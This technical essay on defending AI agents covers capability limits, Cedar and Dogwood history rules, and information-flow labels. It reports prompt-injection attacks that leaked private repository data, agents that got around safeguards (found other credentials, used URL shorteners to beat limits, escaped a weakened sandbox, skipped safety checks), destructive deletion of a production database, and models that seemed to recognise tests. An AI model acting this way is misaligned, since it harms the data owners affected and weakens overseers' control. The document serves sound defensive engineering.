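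Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for AI agents. The harness could give the triage agent a capability to comment only on the issue that started the run, so that a stranger couldn't direct it to post elsewhere. But to trace some bugs, the agent would also need a capability to read a private repository. It would hold both capabilities legitimately, and the model could still copy private text into a comment on that issue.

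*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines freedom from these attacks and relates it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted data or actions. The triage agent can't exclude all such influence, because the content of a bug report should affect the reply.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

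In 2025 Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the private data, and removing any one of them prevents that theft. The triage agent has all three, because it reads private repositories, reads issues written by strangers and posts public comments. A designer can check for all three from a list of the agent's tools, without predicting what the model will do.

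The test doesn't cover harm that involves no leak, such as deleting records. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* uses a broader version that groups access to private data and the power to modify outside systems into one element. Its third element is action without human approval. This version covers an agent that deletes issues or floods a project with comments.

It can be hard to tell whether an element of the trifecta is really absent. GitLab considers the trifecta incomplete for the agents it runs on its servers, because a sandbox blocks outside communication and the agents can write only within one top-level group of projects. But if that group contains both public and private projects, a comment within it can still be public. In one of GitLab's example attacks, an agent in the build system posts an access token as a comment on a public merge request, GitLab's term for a pull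 request.

Meta's Rule of Two, also from 2025, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session unless someone supervises it or another reliable check validates its actions. The properties are processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The rule covers more kinds of damage than Willison's trifecta, but an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm:

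- An agent that reads only trusted input can delete a production database by mistake.
- An agent with no private data can post a stranger's false claims or propose harmful code.
- An agent that cannot act externally can still give its user a wrong answer based on hostile text.

Both rules also require the designer to know which input is untrusted. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the attacker's text arrived in the user's own message, which most designers would count as trusted. Anthropic also warns that if injected text reaches an agent's memory or workspace, the agent reloads it at every start. A session with no new outside input may therefore still contain untrusted text.

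### Harm without an attacker

Brooker argues in *Music To Build Agents By* that the most common problem with agents is their persistence, which is more basic than attacks or false statements by the model. Agents keep working on a problem until they solve it, like the enchanted broom in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which goes on fetching water after the basin is full. People choose agents over fixed workflows because agents find ways around obstacles, but sometimes an obstacle is there for a good reason. Brooker works on Amazon's policy products for agents, so he has a stake in the argument, but several incidents support it.

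In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) reports the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment (a copy of the system for testing) when a credential didn't match. It searched for another and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then made a single call to Railway, PocketOS's infrastructure provider, to delete a storage volume.

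The deleted volume contained the production data and its backups. PocketOS's next most recent full backup was three months old, so staff had to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The project's written rules forbade deletion without permission. According to the agent's later explanation, it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, though a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be inaccurate.

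PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted deleting volumes. A token limited to domains would have prevented the loss, as would a rule that kept the agent from reading the unrelated file. A network rule would have been harder to set, because an agent working on a company's infrastructure may need to contact the provider, and the same deletion call would have been routine for a volume nobody needed.

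Anthropic's October 2026 account of unintended actions on real websites covers more kinds of behaviour than the two cases described earlier. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) lists four: exploiting basic coding flaws, submitting forms, bypassing requirements for tokens or fees, and using short web addresses to get around other limits.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the false tip came from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in the tip form as someone who might have information. Search Engine Journal reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting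 forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone.

The website marked the tip as spam, and the tip never reached the police centre that vets them. But Anthropic took more than two months to discover the submission. The network would have carried it like any other visitor's form. The agent had access to untrusted web pages and could act externally, but it needed no private data, so the Rule of Two would have permitted this test.

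In another case, an unreleased research model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Submitting the practice copy would have been harmless. Several models also used public link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic had set the limit partly to block injection attacks, and the shortened addresses defeated that purpose while staying within the limit.

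An operator's mistake can also change what a request does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Intrusions that would have been part of the exercise in a simulation therefore affected real organisations. A working network block would have prevented all four incidents. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

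### What tests in a weakened sandbox show

Anthropic also measures how readily its models go beyond a sandbox when they can. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Anthropic counted the scenarios in which the model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox.

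| Model | Scenarios in which it used them |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The highest rate is more than twelve times the lowest. A company that switches models may therefore change its risk considerably, even if it keeps the same sandbox.

These rates don't predict how often a model will escape in ordinary work, because most of the scenarios forced the model to choose between escaping and failing. In an assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a group of unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. One scenario can involve many outputs, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 21% in the table, but it suggests such behaviour is much rarer in normal use.

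The artificial setting also doesn't fully explain the high rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines another unusual setting, a security exercise that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with real internet access and without the safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

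Testing a weakened sandbox can't show how well an intact one contains a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a review of recent internal tests found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's sandbox tools, but did find configuration mistakes that models had used. However, an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

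The rate for Mythos 5.2 may be low partly because the model recognised the test. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% rate is therefore better evidence of improvement since Mythos 5 than of a specific level of risk. Even a rate of zero would not rule out the triage agent's leak, because the agent can publish a private file without leaving its sandbox.

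### Removing tools, and the work that goes with them

Removing tools is the most reliable remedy. If the triage agent has no access to private repositories, no issue can make it publish their code. GitLab recommends giving each agent only the tools its task requires. A code-review agent, for example, doesn't need to run commands. GitLab says a narrower task also improves the model's output.

Some access can be removed without making an agent less useful. The PocketOS agent's work, for example, did not require a domain token that could delete storage volumes. But most of the triage agent's remaining access serves a purpose, so removing it makes the agent less useful.

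| Access removed | Harm prevented | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private repositories | Leaks of private source code | Tracing bugs that start in private services |
| Issues filed by outsiders | Instructions from strangers in issues | Answering public bug reports, the agent's main job |
| Comments and pull requests | Public leaks and unwanted posts | Immediate replies and proposed fixes |
| Shell commands | Damage from hostile scripts | Reproducing bugs and testing fixes |

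Suppose a customer reports that the company's public client library fails whenever an invoice has a certain date. The fault is in a private server program that misreads the date. If the agent has access to that program, it can find the faulty line and tell the customer how to avoid the error. Otherwise, it can show that the client sends a correct request, but a maintainer has to find the cause.

GitLab gives two examples of removing only part of an agent's access. In the first, the agent can read many sources but can write only to the user's own machine, so the user can check its work before publishing anything. The triage agent could likewise save its replies as drafts, but customers would have to wait for a maintainer to post them. In the second, the agent can write widely but read only from trusted, private sources. That would exclude the public issues the triage agent is meant to answer.

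The company could also use two agents. One would see only public code and answer outsiders, while the other would read private code and report only to staff. The agents could still do most of the diagnostic work, but a maintainer would have to decide what to tell the customer. A hostile issue could mislead the second agent into writing a false report.

Before choosing, the company should check how many issues in a sample of past ones required private code. If few did, it should remove the agent's access to the private repositories and let maintainers handle those cases. If many did, it may reasonably keep the access, but it then needs a check that accounts for where a comment's text came from.

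## Checking each tool call against rules and past actions

The triage agent's gateway already blocks some requests based on their host, operation or credential. It could also block requests based on what the agent did earlier in the run, such as opening a private file. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway.

### One way out of the sandbox

In the design Brooker calls a box, the agent runs in an isolated environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, which provides the agent's tools and checks every call to them. He wants this control to be strong, deterministic, exact and, above all, outside the agent.

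Brooker argues that people choose agents over fixed workflows for their flexibility, and that controls that try to limit an agent's reasoning take away some of that flexibility without guaranteeing what the agent will do. He thinks careful prompting helps agents succeed more often and at lower cost, but that it isn't enough for safety.

A limit on tool calls doesn't restrict how the model plans. If the gateway permits one refund per order, up to the purchase price, the company can work out the most it could lose to refunds without knowing which prompt injections exist. The calculation assumes that the refund tool does nothing else, and Brooker notes that nobody should be able to make a tool produce unexpected side effects. He expects such limits to become more important as models improve and work on longer problems.

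### A refund limit in Cedar

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for hosting agents, has a gateway of this kind. AWS launched AgentCore's rule system in 2025 and announced its general release in March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*. The rules use Cedar, an open-source language for specifying who may do what. *Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) had proposed a similar system, in which each rule has a triggering event, a condition and a response, such as asking the user to confirm.

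Brooker's Cedar policy for a customer-service agent permits a refund only if the request meets four conditions:

| Part of the request | Condition |
|---|---|
| Caller | A logged-in user with the username `refund-agent` |
| Action | The `process_refund` tool |
| Resource | The company's refund gateway |
| Argument | `amount < 500` |

Suppose a customer persuades the agent to refund $900. The caller, tool and gateway all match the rule, but the rule permits only refunds below $500. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, so the gateway refuses the refund. A company can also write `forbid` rules, which override any `permit` rule.

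AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* points out that the username comes from a login token the model can't alter, but the model chooses the refund amount. The policy caps that amount without checking that it is correct, so the model could still refund $499 on a $20 order. The refund service has to compare the amount with the order.

Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier requests, so evaluation is fast and software can analyse the rules mathematically. But without that memory, the gateway checks each request separately. If the agent requests three refunds of $499, the gateway permits all of them and the company pays out $1,497. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this, because the agent can still make ten requests for $149 and receive $1,490. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes the same problem with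 an agent that places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, while nothing compares the total with the budget.

### Rules over the agent's history

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on past events. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains that the Dogwood interpreter checks each condition against the agent's history and passes the result to Cedar, which decides whether to allow the tool call.

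In AgentCore, the history consists of three kinds of event. A request event records a call and its arguments. A response event records a successful call and its output, and an error event records a call that failed or that the gateway denied. Rules can search these events, count them or add up their values.

| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Order of actions | Transfer money only if the agent verified the caller's identity for the same account in the past 15 minutes |
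| Running total | Block a transfer that would take the past 12 hours' total above $50,000 |
| Rate limit | Allow at most three refund attempts on one account in an hour |
| One-use approval | Allow a transfer only if no other transfer has finished since the last approval |
| No sending after a sensitive read | Block outbound web requests once the agent has read a file of customer data |

A running total closes the gap in the refund policy. Suppose the company adds a `forbid` rule with a limit of $1,000 in 24 hours. If refund request $i$ arrives at time $t_i$ for amount $a_i$, then at time $t$ the gateway computes

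$$S(t) = \sum_{t-24\text{h} \,\le\, t_i \,\le\, t} a_i$$

The sum includes the current request, and the rule blocks that request if $S(t) > 1000$. The original policy still applies to each refund.

| Refund request | Below $500? | Running total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $499 | Yes | $499 | Allow |
| $499 | Yes | $998 | Allow |
| $499 | Yes | $1,497 | Deny |

Within one session, the company now loses at most $1,000 in any 24 hours instead of an unlimited amount. If the agent then requests a $2 refund, the outcome depends on whether the earlier denied request counts towards the total. If it doesn't, the new total is exactly $1,000 and the gateway allows the refund. If it does, the total is $1,499 and the gateway refuses. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes request events as a record of authorised requests, but AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon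 Bedrock AgentCore* also counts denied attempts. A company should test which applies before relying on either.

Whether a rule counts requests or responses also matters when an agent makes several calls at once. In an example that InfoQ reports, three transfers of $2,000 arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up responses allows all three because none has finished yet, while one that adds up requests blocks the third. For approvals, though, a rule should check for a response, since a request shows only that the agent asked for approval.

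### Sessions and the event log

The running total covers only one session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session ID, and a new ID starts a new count. The harness should set the ID somewhere the agent's code can't change it. Even then, a customer who opens three conversations could get $998 in each, or $2,994 in all.

AgentCore also has rate limits that apply to each user across tools and models. They cover the number of requests, the tokens a model processes and how long connections stay open, but not amounts of money. A limit on refunds per customer therefore belongs in the refund service, which handles every refund regardless of the session.

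The rules also depend on an accurate event log. A false timestamp could make an old approval look recent, and a missing event could lower a total. According to InfoQ, anyone who builds their own system around Dogwood needs trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and a strict separation between customers' histories. The log can also contain sensitive data from tool calls, so it needs protection. AWS says its open-source interpreter is for testing the language, not for production.

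### One history for commands, scripts and tools

A gateway for tool calls works well when an agent has a few specific tools, such as one that issues refunds. It works less well for a coding agent, because a rule on a shell command can't check what a script does after the command starts it.

Strands Box, which AWS released in October 2026, checks actions at a lower level. It is a developer preview for Macs with Apple silicon. A Seatbelt sandbox closes other routes out, and the agent's actions pass through four checkpoints:

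- a shell interpreter for commands
- a Python interpreter for Python code
- a broker for calls to MCP servers
- a gateway for network traffic, which also replaces placeholder credentials with real ones.

At each checkpoint, a Dogwood engine on the user's machine denies any action that no rule permits. All four checkpoints add events to one shared history, so a rule can take into account earlier actions in other tools. For example, an agent might print a customer file with a shell command and then run a Python script that uploads data. If a rule blocks web requests after such a read, the engine blocks the upload. By contrast, in the coding agents that Li and colleagues tested, a write blocked in the file tool succeeded through the shell.

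Help Net Security also reports an example rule that lets an agent run `git push`, which sends its changes to a shared repository, only after the tests pass. The rule doesn't check the quality of the tests, so an agent that can edit them can make them pass.

Files that the user grants directly in the configuration file `box.toml` bypass the policy engine. The operating system still limits access to them, but the history does not record when the agent reads them. If a user granted the customer-data folder this way, the rule against uploads would never apply. To bring a file under a rule, the user has to leave it out of those direct grants and let the agent reach it through the interpreters. The interpreters and traffic interceptors also enlarge the trusted computing base.

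AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes a simpler alternative called Rex. Rex runs scripts written in Rhai, a small language that can access the system only through operations that Rex supplies. Rex checks each operation against a Cedar policy. However, the agent can't reuse existing shell or Python scripts.

### How Microsoft moved controls away from its agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Microsoft describes four incidents, none involving an attacker, that led its engineers to move controls out of the agent's reach.

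| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
|---|---|
| When its GitHub token expired, it copied the login procedure from the harness's source code and got a researcher to complete the login | It moved the agent's code into a microVM, away from the harness and real credentials |
| It sent a test screenshot to a public text-recognition service because it had no tool for reading images | It blocked network access by default |
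| It found a customer's credential and saved it to memory with a note never to use it | It is testing a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them |
| It shut down a virtual machine after completing three of five required safety checks | It requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions |

In the fourth incident, a logging service was unavailable, and the agent relied on its memory of an earlier case where a shutdown was safe. A history rule could have prevented the shutdown without judging the agent's reasoning. The company would write five `forbid` rules, one for each check, each blocking the shutdown unless the history contains a recent, successful result from that check on the same machine. The gateway would refuse the shutdown because two results were missing.

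An agent shut down a machine through a path that Microsoft's approval policy didn't cover. A rule based on the agent's past actions would also have failed unless it covered that path. Microsoft has since found a similar gap, where the agent could use another channel to perform an action that was blocked in one tool. It also found that, after the initial review, an MCP server could expand what its tools did, and the protocol offered no way to detect this.

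Requiring a person to approve every change is safe but slow, so Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action's risk based on the operation, its target and the evidence for taking it. The guard might automatically allow a restart of an unresponsive test machine but hold the same command for a person's approval if the target is an important production server. Fixed rules can't easily make this distinction unless someone has listed the important servers, but a risk score is a judgement and can be wrong.

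Before the model starts work, Microsoft also limits which tools, credentials and memories the agent can use, based on the role of the person using it. Several people share one agent, and without these limits someone with few permissions might use it to do things they couldn't do themselves.

### Who writes the rules, and how they go wrong

AWS expects security, compliance and operations teams to write AgentCore's rules without changing the agent's code. Many of them don't know Cedar or Dogwood, but they can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft it.

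AWS runs two automatic checks on a draft Cedar rule. The first confirms that the rule refers to real tools and arguments. The second uses mathematical analysis to look for logical errors. It can find a rule that permits nothing because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, or one that permits everything because it applies to orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100. It also finds conflicts between rules, such as one that permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another that forbids them refunds below $500.

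AWS can't run this analysis on Dogwood's conditions about past events. According to InfoQ, that is why AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. A compiler still checks that a Dogwood rule is well formed, but AWS warns that a well-formed rule may not mean what its author intended.

Rules written in English often leave out details that the draft has to supply. "No more than three refunds an hour" could mean three per customer or three per account, and it could count all attempts or only completed refunds. Some instructions can't become rules at all, such as "Act in the customer's best interest," which doesn't specify an action to block. A rule can reject a message that contains a Social Security number, but it can't remove the number, because the policy engine can only permit or deny. AWS's drafting tool sets such instructions aside, and the company has to enforce them some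 other way.

Even experts make mistakes with these languages. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) is a tutorial on a fictional private-banking agent, and several of its published rules don't do what the text says:

- The agent should lose the ability to trade after 15 minutes without contact from an advisor. The rule permits trades unless the advisor was in contact during the past 15 minutes, which is the reverse.
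- A session should not exceed $60,000 in trades, but the rule adds up values from price look-ups instead of trades.
- A trade should require a recent price, and a trade over $25,000 should also require approval. The tutorial writes these as separate `permit` rules, and a request needs to satisfy only one of them. The rule about approval permits any trade below $25,000, so a $15,000 trade goes through without a price look-up.

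A reversed condition can be valid Dogwood, so a compiler won't necessarily find it. The company should test each rule on short sequences of calls whose correct decisions it knows, including some that the rule must block and some just above and below a limit. Testing the banking rules together on a $15,000 trade with no price look-up would have exposed the third mistake. AgentCore also has a log-only mode that shows what a rule would decide on real traffic without enforcing the decision.

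Brooker concedes that Dogwood rules can look hard to read and write, but says leading coding agents already write them well. A person still has to check that a drafted rule matches the intended one, and the agent it governs must not be able to change it.

### A history rule for the triage agent

The company could forbid the triage agent from posting comments or opening pull requests once it has read a private repository in the same run. This rule would have stopped the leak in the GitLost case, but it also blocks harmless replies:

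| Request | Decision |
|---|---|
| Read a stranger's issue | Allow |
| Read a file in the public repository | Allow |
| Read a file in a private repository | Allow, and record the read |
| Post a comment that quotes the private file | Deny |
| Post a comment that says "Version 4.2 fixes this", based on public release notes | Deny |

The history records that the agent read a private file, but not whether a later comment contains any of the file's content, so the rule treats every later comment as a possible leak. In the earlier example of the misread invoice date, the agent could find the fault in the private server program but could no longer tell the customer how to avoid it. The rule still restricts the agent less than removing access to the private repositories would, because the agent can investigate such bugs for staff and reply freely in runs that involve only public code.

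The rule can also miss a leak. If the agent saved private code to a memory file in an earlier session, it could post that code in a new session whose history contains no private read. The same could happen if the rule doesn't list a search tool that returns extracts from private files.

Dogwood can compare values exactly, for example to require that the account in a transfer matches one from an earlier look-up. This works for account numbers but not for source code, because the model can summarise or reword the code, such as in a comment that reveals how a private program works without repeating any of its lines.

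The company can recover some of the lost replies by adding an exception for comments that a maintainer has approved since the private read. Each approval should cover one comment, and the rule should block that comment if its text has changed at all since approval. Maintainers would then review only comments from runs that opened private code. To let the harmless ones through without review, the gateway would need to track which data had influenced each comment.

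## Labelling data and blocking forbidden flows

An information-flow policy is a rule about where data may go and what it may influence, based on where it came from. To enforce one, the harness or a gateway labels each piece of data the agent receives and applies the same label to whatever the agent produces from that data. The two identical comments about the billing service's retries would then carry different labels, because one resulted from a maintainer's request and the other from a stranger's issue. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, concludes that an action can be unsafe because of what influenced it, not only because of its content.

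### Lattices and noninterference

The approach is decades older than language models. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Dorothy Denning arranged security labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both. Data may move only to a place with an equally or more restrictive label.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this model to agents. Each label combines an integrity level, either trusted ($\mathbf{T}$) or untrusted ($\mathbf{U}$), with a confidentiality level, either public ($\mathbf{L}$, for low) or private ($\mathbf{H}$, for high). Untrusted is more restrictive than trusted, and private is more restrictive than public.

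An operation called the join, $\sqcup$, gives the label for data with several sources. A stranger's public issue has the label $(\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{L})$ and a file in a private repository has $(\mathbf{T}, \mathbf{H})$. Anything that depends on both gets

$$(\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{L}) \sqcup (\mathbf{T}, \mathbf{H}) = (\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{H})$$

because one untrusted source makes the result untrusted and one private source makes it private.

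Labels can also list the people allowed to read data. The permitted readers of a result are the intersection of its sources' readers. For example, if A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. Integrity labels can instead list the people who could have written to the data. These lists combine as a union, since anyone who could write to either document may have influenced the summary.

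Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a very strict standard of enforcement, called noninterference, in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second can see. Applied to data, this means that changing private data must not change anything the public can see. Write $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ if two versions of the stored data agree on everything public, although their private parts may differ. A system $P$ that turns stored data into new stored data satisfies noninterference if, for all $d_1$ and $d_2$,

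$$d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2 \implies P(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} P(d_2)$$

Costa and colleagues consider this too strict for agents. Enforcing it would essentially forbid an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading anything private, much like the history rule the company considered for the triage agent.

Costa and colleagues settle for explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference that applies the same test to one fixed sequence of actions. If $g$ is the effect of that sequence on the stored data, then $d_1 =_{\mathbf{L}} d_2$ must imply $g(d_1) =_{\mathbf{L}} g(d_2)$. Suppose a private setting determines which of two stock replies an agent posts. Neither reply contains private data, so explicit secrecy holds. But someone who knows how the agent chooses can work out the setting from the reply, which noninterference would not allow. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover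 side channels such as timing. Costa and colleagues point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on smartphones, make the same compromise.

### How FIDES checks a tool call

Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that tracks labels through the agent loop. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The harness labels the standing instructions and the user's request as trusted and public. Each tool labels the data it returns. One label can cover the whole result, or individual fields can have their own, such as a trusted timestamp and an untrusted message body.
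2. The harness adds the result to the model's context and updates the context's label to the join of everything in it. The model's next output gets the same label, because the harness can't tell which parts of the context influenced it.
3. If the output is a tool call, a policy engine compares the labels on the call and its arguments with the policy for that tool. If the call breaks the policy, the harness refuses it and tells the model, which can then try something else.
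4. If the call goes ahead, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Any stored data that the tool changed gets this label too.

The model doesn't assign labels or make the decision in step 3, so persuading the model doesn't let an attacker change either.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The action policy permits a consequential tool call, such as a bank transfer, only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. The release policy lets an agent send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is allowed to read the data.

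The release policy alone stops an agent from sending private data to the wrong people, but injected text can still make the agent act. The action policy alone stops injected text from triggering a consequential action, but an agent that has read only trusted data can still send private data to anyone. A company that needs both guarantees can apply both policies to the same tool.

Both policies assume that the user's message is trustworthy. In Anthropic's phishing exercise it wasn't, so the transfer of credentials would have passed the action policy. The release policy would have stopped it if the credentials file had a label naming the employee as its only reader.

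### An email the agent should not send

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. The agent reads both emails before writing to Marco, so the permitted readers of its reply are

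$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

Marco isn't in this set, so the agent can't send him the reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied on its own.

The policy engine doesn't need to detect sales figures or infer what Marco wants. But this means it would also hold back a reply that only confirmed a meeting time, because the model had read Priya's email before writing it.

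### How a public issue drew out private data

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on agents that use GitHub's MCP server. The researchers set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and filed a hostile issue in the public repository. When the user asked Claude Desktop to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and posted a public pull request that revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to allow calls permanently.

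In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison described the attack as an example of his lethal trifecta. The GitLost attack of July 2026 followed the same path through GitHub's own agent workflows. The agent in that attack started when someone assigned the issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026).

Invariant Labs found no flaw in the MCP server's code and said GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server alone. Levi's team likewise said GitLost couldn't be fixed in code. But a harness that tracks labels can block this leak even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The table traces the labels for the triage agent.

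| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards | Public comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts with the company's instructions | Trusted, public | Trusted, public | Allowed |
| The agent reads a stranger's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| It reads a file in the public repository | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| It reads a file in a private repository | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Blocked |

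The release policy blocks the comment because anyone can read a public issue, but only staff may read the private file. The company can't also apply the action policy to comments, because every run starts with a stranger's issue and the agent would never be able to reply.

For a simple run like this, the labels give the same result as the history rule. But they cover cases that the history rule handles badly:

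- If a search tool returns extracts from private files, it labels them as private, so nobody has to remember to name that tool in a rule.
- If the agent saves private code to a memory file, the file keeps its label, and a later session that reads it can't post public comments.
- If an issue is in a private repository and all its readers may see the code, the agent can comment there without an exception to the rule.

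### What vendors offer in 2026

Several products now use labels, but none of those in the table covers everything an agent does.

| Product | What it does | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's MCP server | Adds labels to tool results if the operator turns this on | Leaves enforcement to other software |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | Tracks the context's label and checks some GitHub tools, as an experiment | Does not cover all tools or other MCP servers |
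| Microsoft Agent Framework | Tracks labels and checks each tool against limits that its developer sets | Experimental, and available only for Python |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Hides content below a chosen integrity level from the agent | Tracks private data but does not stop leaks |

The package in GitHub's server only defines labels and leaves enforcement to a separate service, according to its version 1.0.5 documentation, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026). Turning on the labels therefore protects nothing unless the user's agent software also checks them. Copilot CLI checks them only if the user sets a flag called `FIDES_IFC`.

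Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced the Agent Framework feature in May. Its example is also an agent that triages GitHub issues. The developer limits the comment tool to public data and blocks any call to the file-writing tool from an untrusted context. If a malicious issue gets the model to open a file of passwords, the agent can read the file but can't post a comment afterwards. The developer can also set the framework to require approval instead of blocking calls, or only to record which calls it would have blocked.

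The launch post says that if a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats its output as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation says the default is untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. That is true for integrity, but "public" is the least restrictive confidentiality label. If the unlabelled tool reads private files, the agent could still post their contents. A company with private data should set the default to private.

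GitHub Agentic Workflows filters what the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five integrity levels, from merged code at the top to content from blocked users at the bottom. If a maintainer sets the minimum to `approved`, a stranger's issue never reaches the agent, which would have prevented an attack like GitLost. But the triage agent's main job is to answer strangers, so it needs protection against leaks between repositories instead, which GitHub Next says integrity filtering can't provide.

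Microsoft has also released an open-source gateway that labels results from MCP servers that don't label their own. For each tool, someone has to describe the structure of its output, write a function that labels it, and write or choose a policy. A cruder method uses the descriptions servers already publish about their tools. For example, the gateway can treat results from the open web as untrusted and results that require a login as private.

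### Labels that spread too far

The context's label can become more restrictive during a run but not less, so once the triage agent reads a private file, everything it writes afterwards is private. Similarly, the list of permitted readers can shrink but not grow. If the agent combines files from two private repositories with no collaborators in common, nobody is allowed to read the result.

The 2026 survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* calls this label creep and warns that it can make agents unusable unless labels can be relaxed safely. In one of Costa and colleagues' test environments, a simulated Slack workspace, turning on the policies cut a basic agent's task completion rate from 93% to 20%.

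Some of this loss is avoidable. In one Slack task, the user had already named the channel, but the model still listed all the channels, which needlessly made its context untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the model about labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. The company can also start a new context for each issue and tell the triage agent to search public code before private code.

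The rest of the problem is harder because a model's context mixes everything it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a tracker can label individual variables in an ordinary program, but a model processes a stream of tokens that may combine several sources. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds that labels can be lost when models paraphrase and combine their inputs. It also says that treating everything derived from untrusted data as untrusted could block much useful work.

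Costa and colleagues describe a method for making labels more precise. It looks for a smaller set of messages that leads the model to a similar answer. The harness then regenerates the answer from that set, so the answer needs to carry only those messages' labels.

*AgentKernel* (2026) labels each item in an agent's memory separately instead of giving the whole session one label. This lets the agent do more, but an attacker can write text that makes it hard to tell which sources an item came from, so the item may get too weak a label. A single session label avoids that error, but *AgentKernel* calls it impractical for interactive agents.

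*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with its own tracker, NeuroTaint, on 400 test scenarios. The table shows three groups of them.

| Type of scenario | Number | FIDES errors | NeuroTaint errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data flows to the sensitive action | 140 | 94 false alarms | 1 false alarm |
| Data influences which actions the agent takes | 40 | 23 missed | 3 missed |
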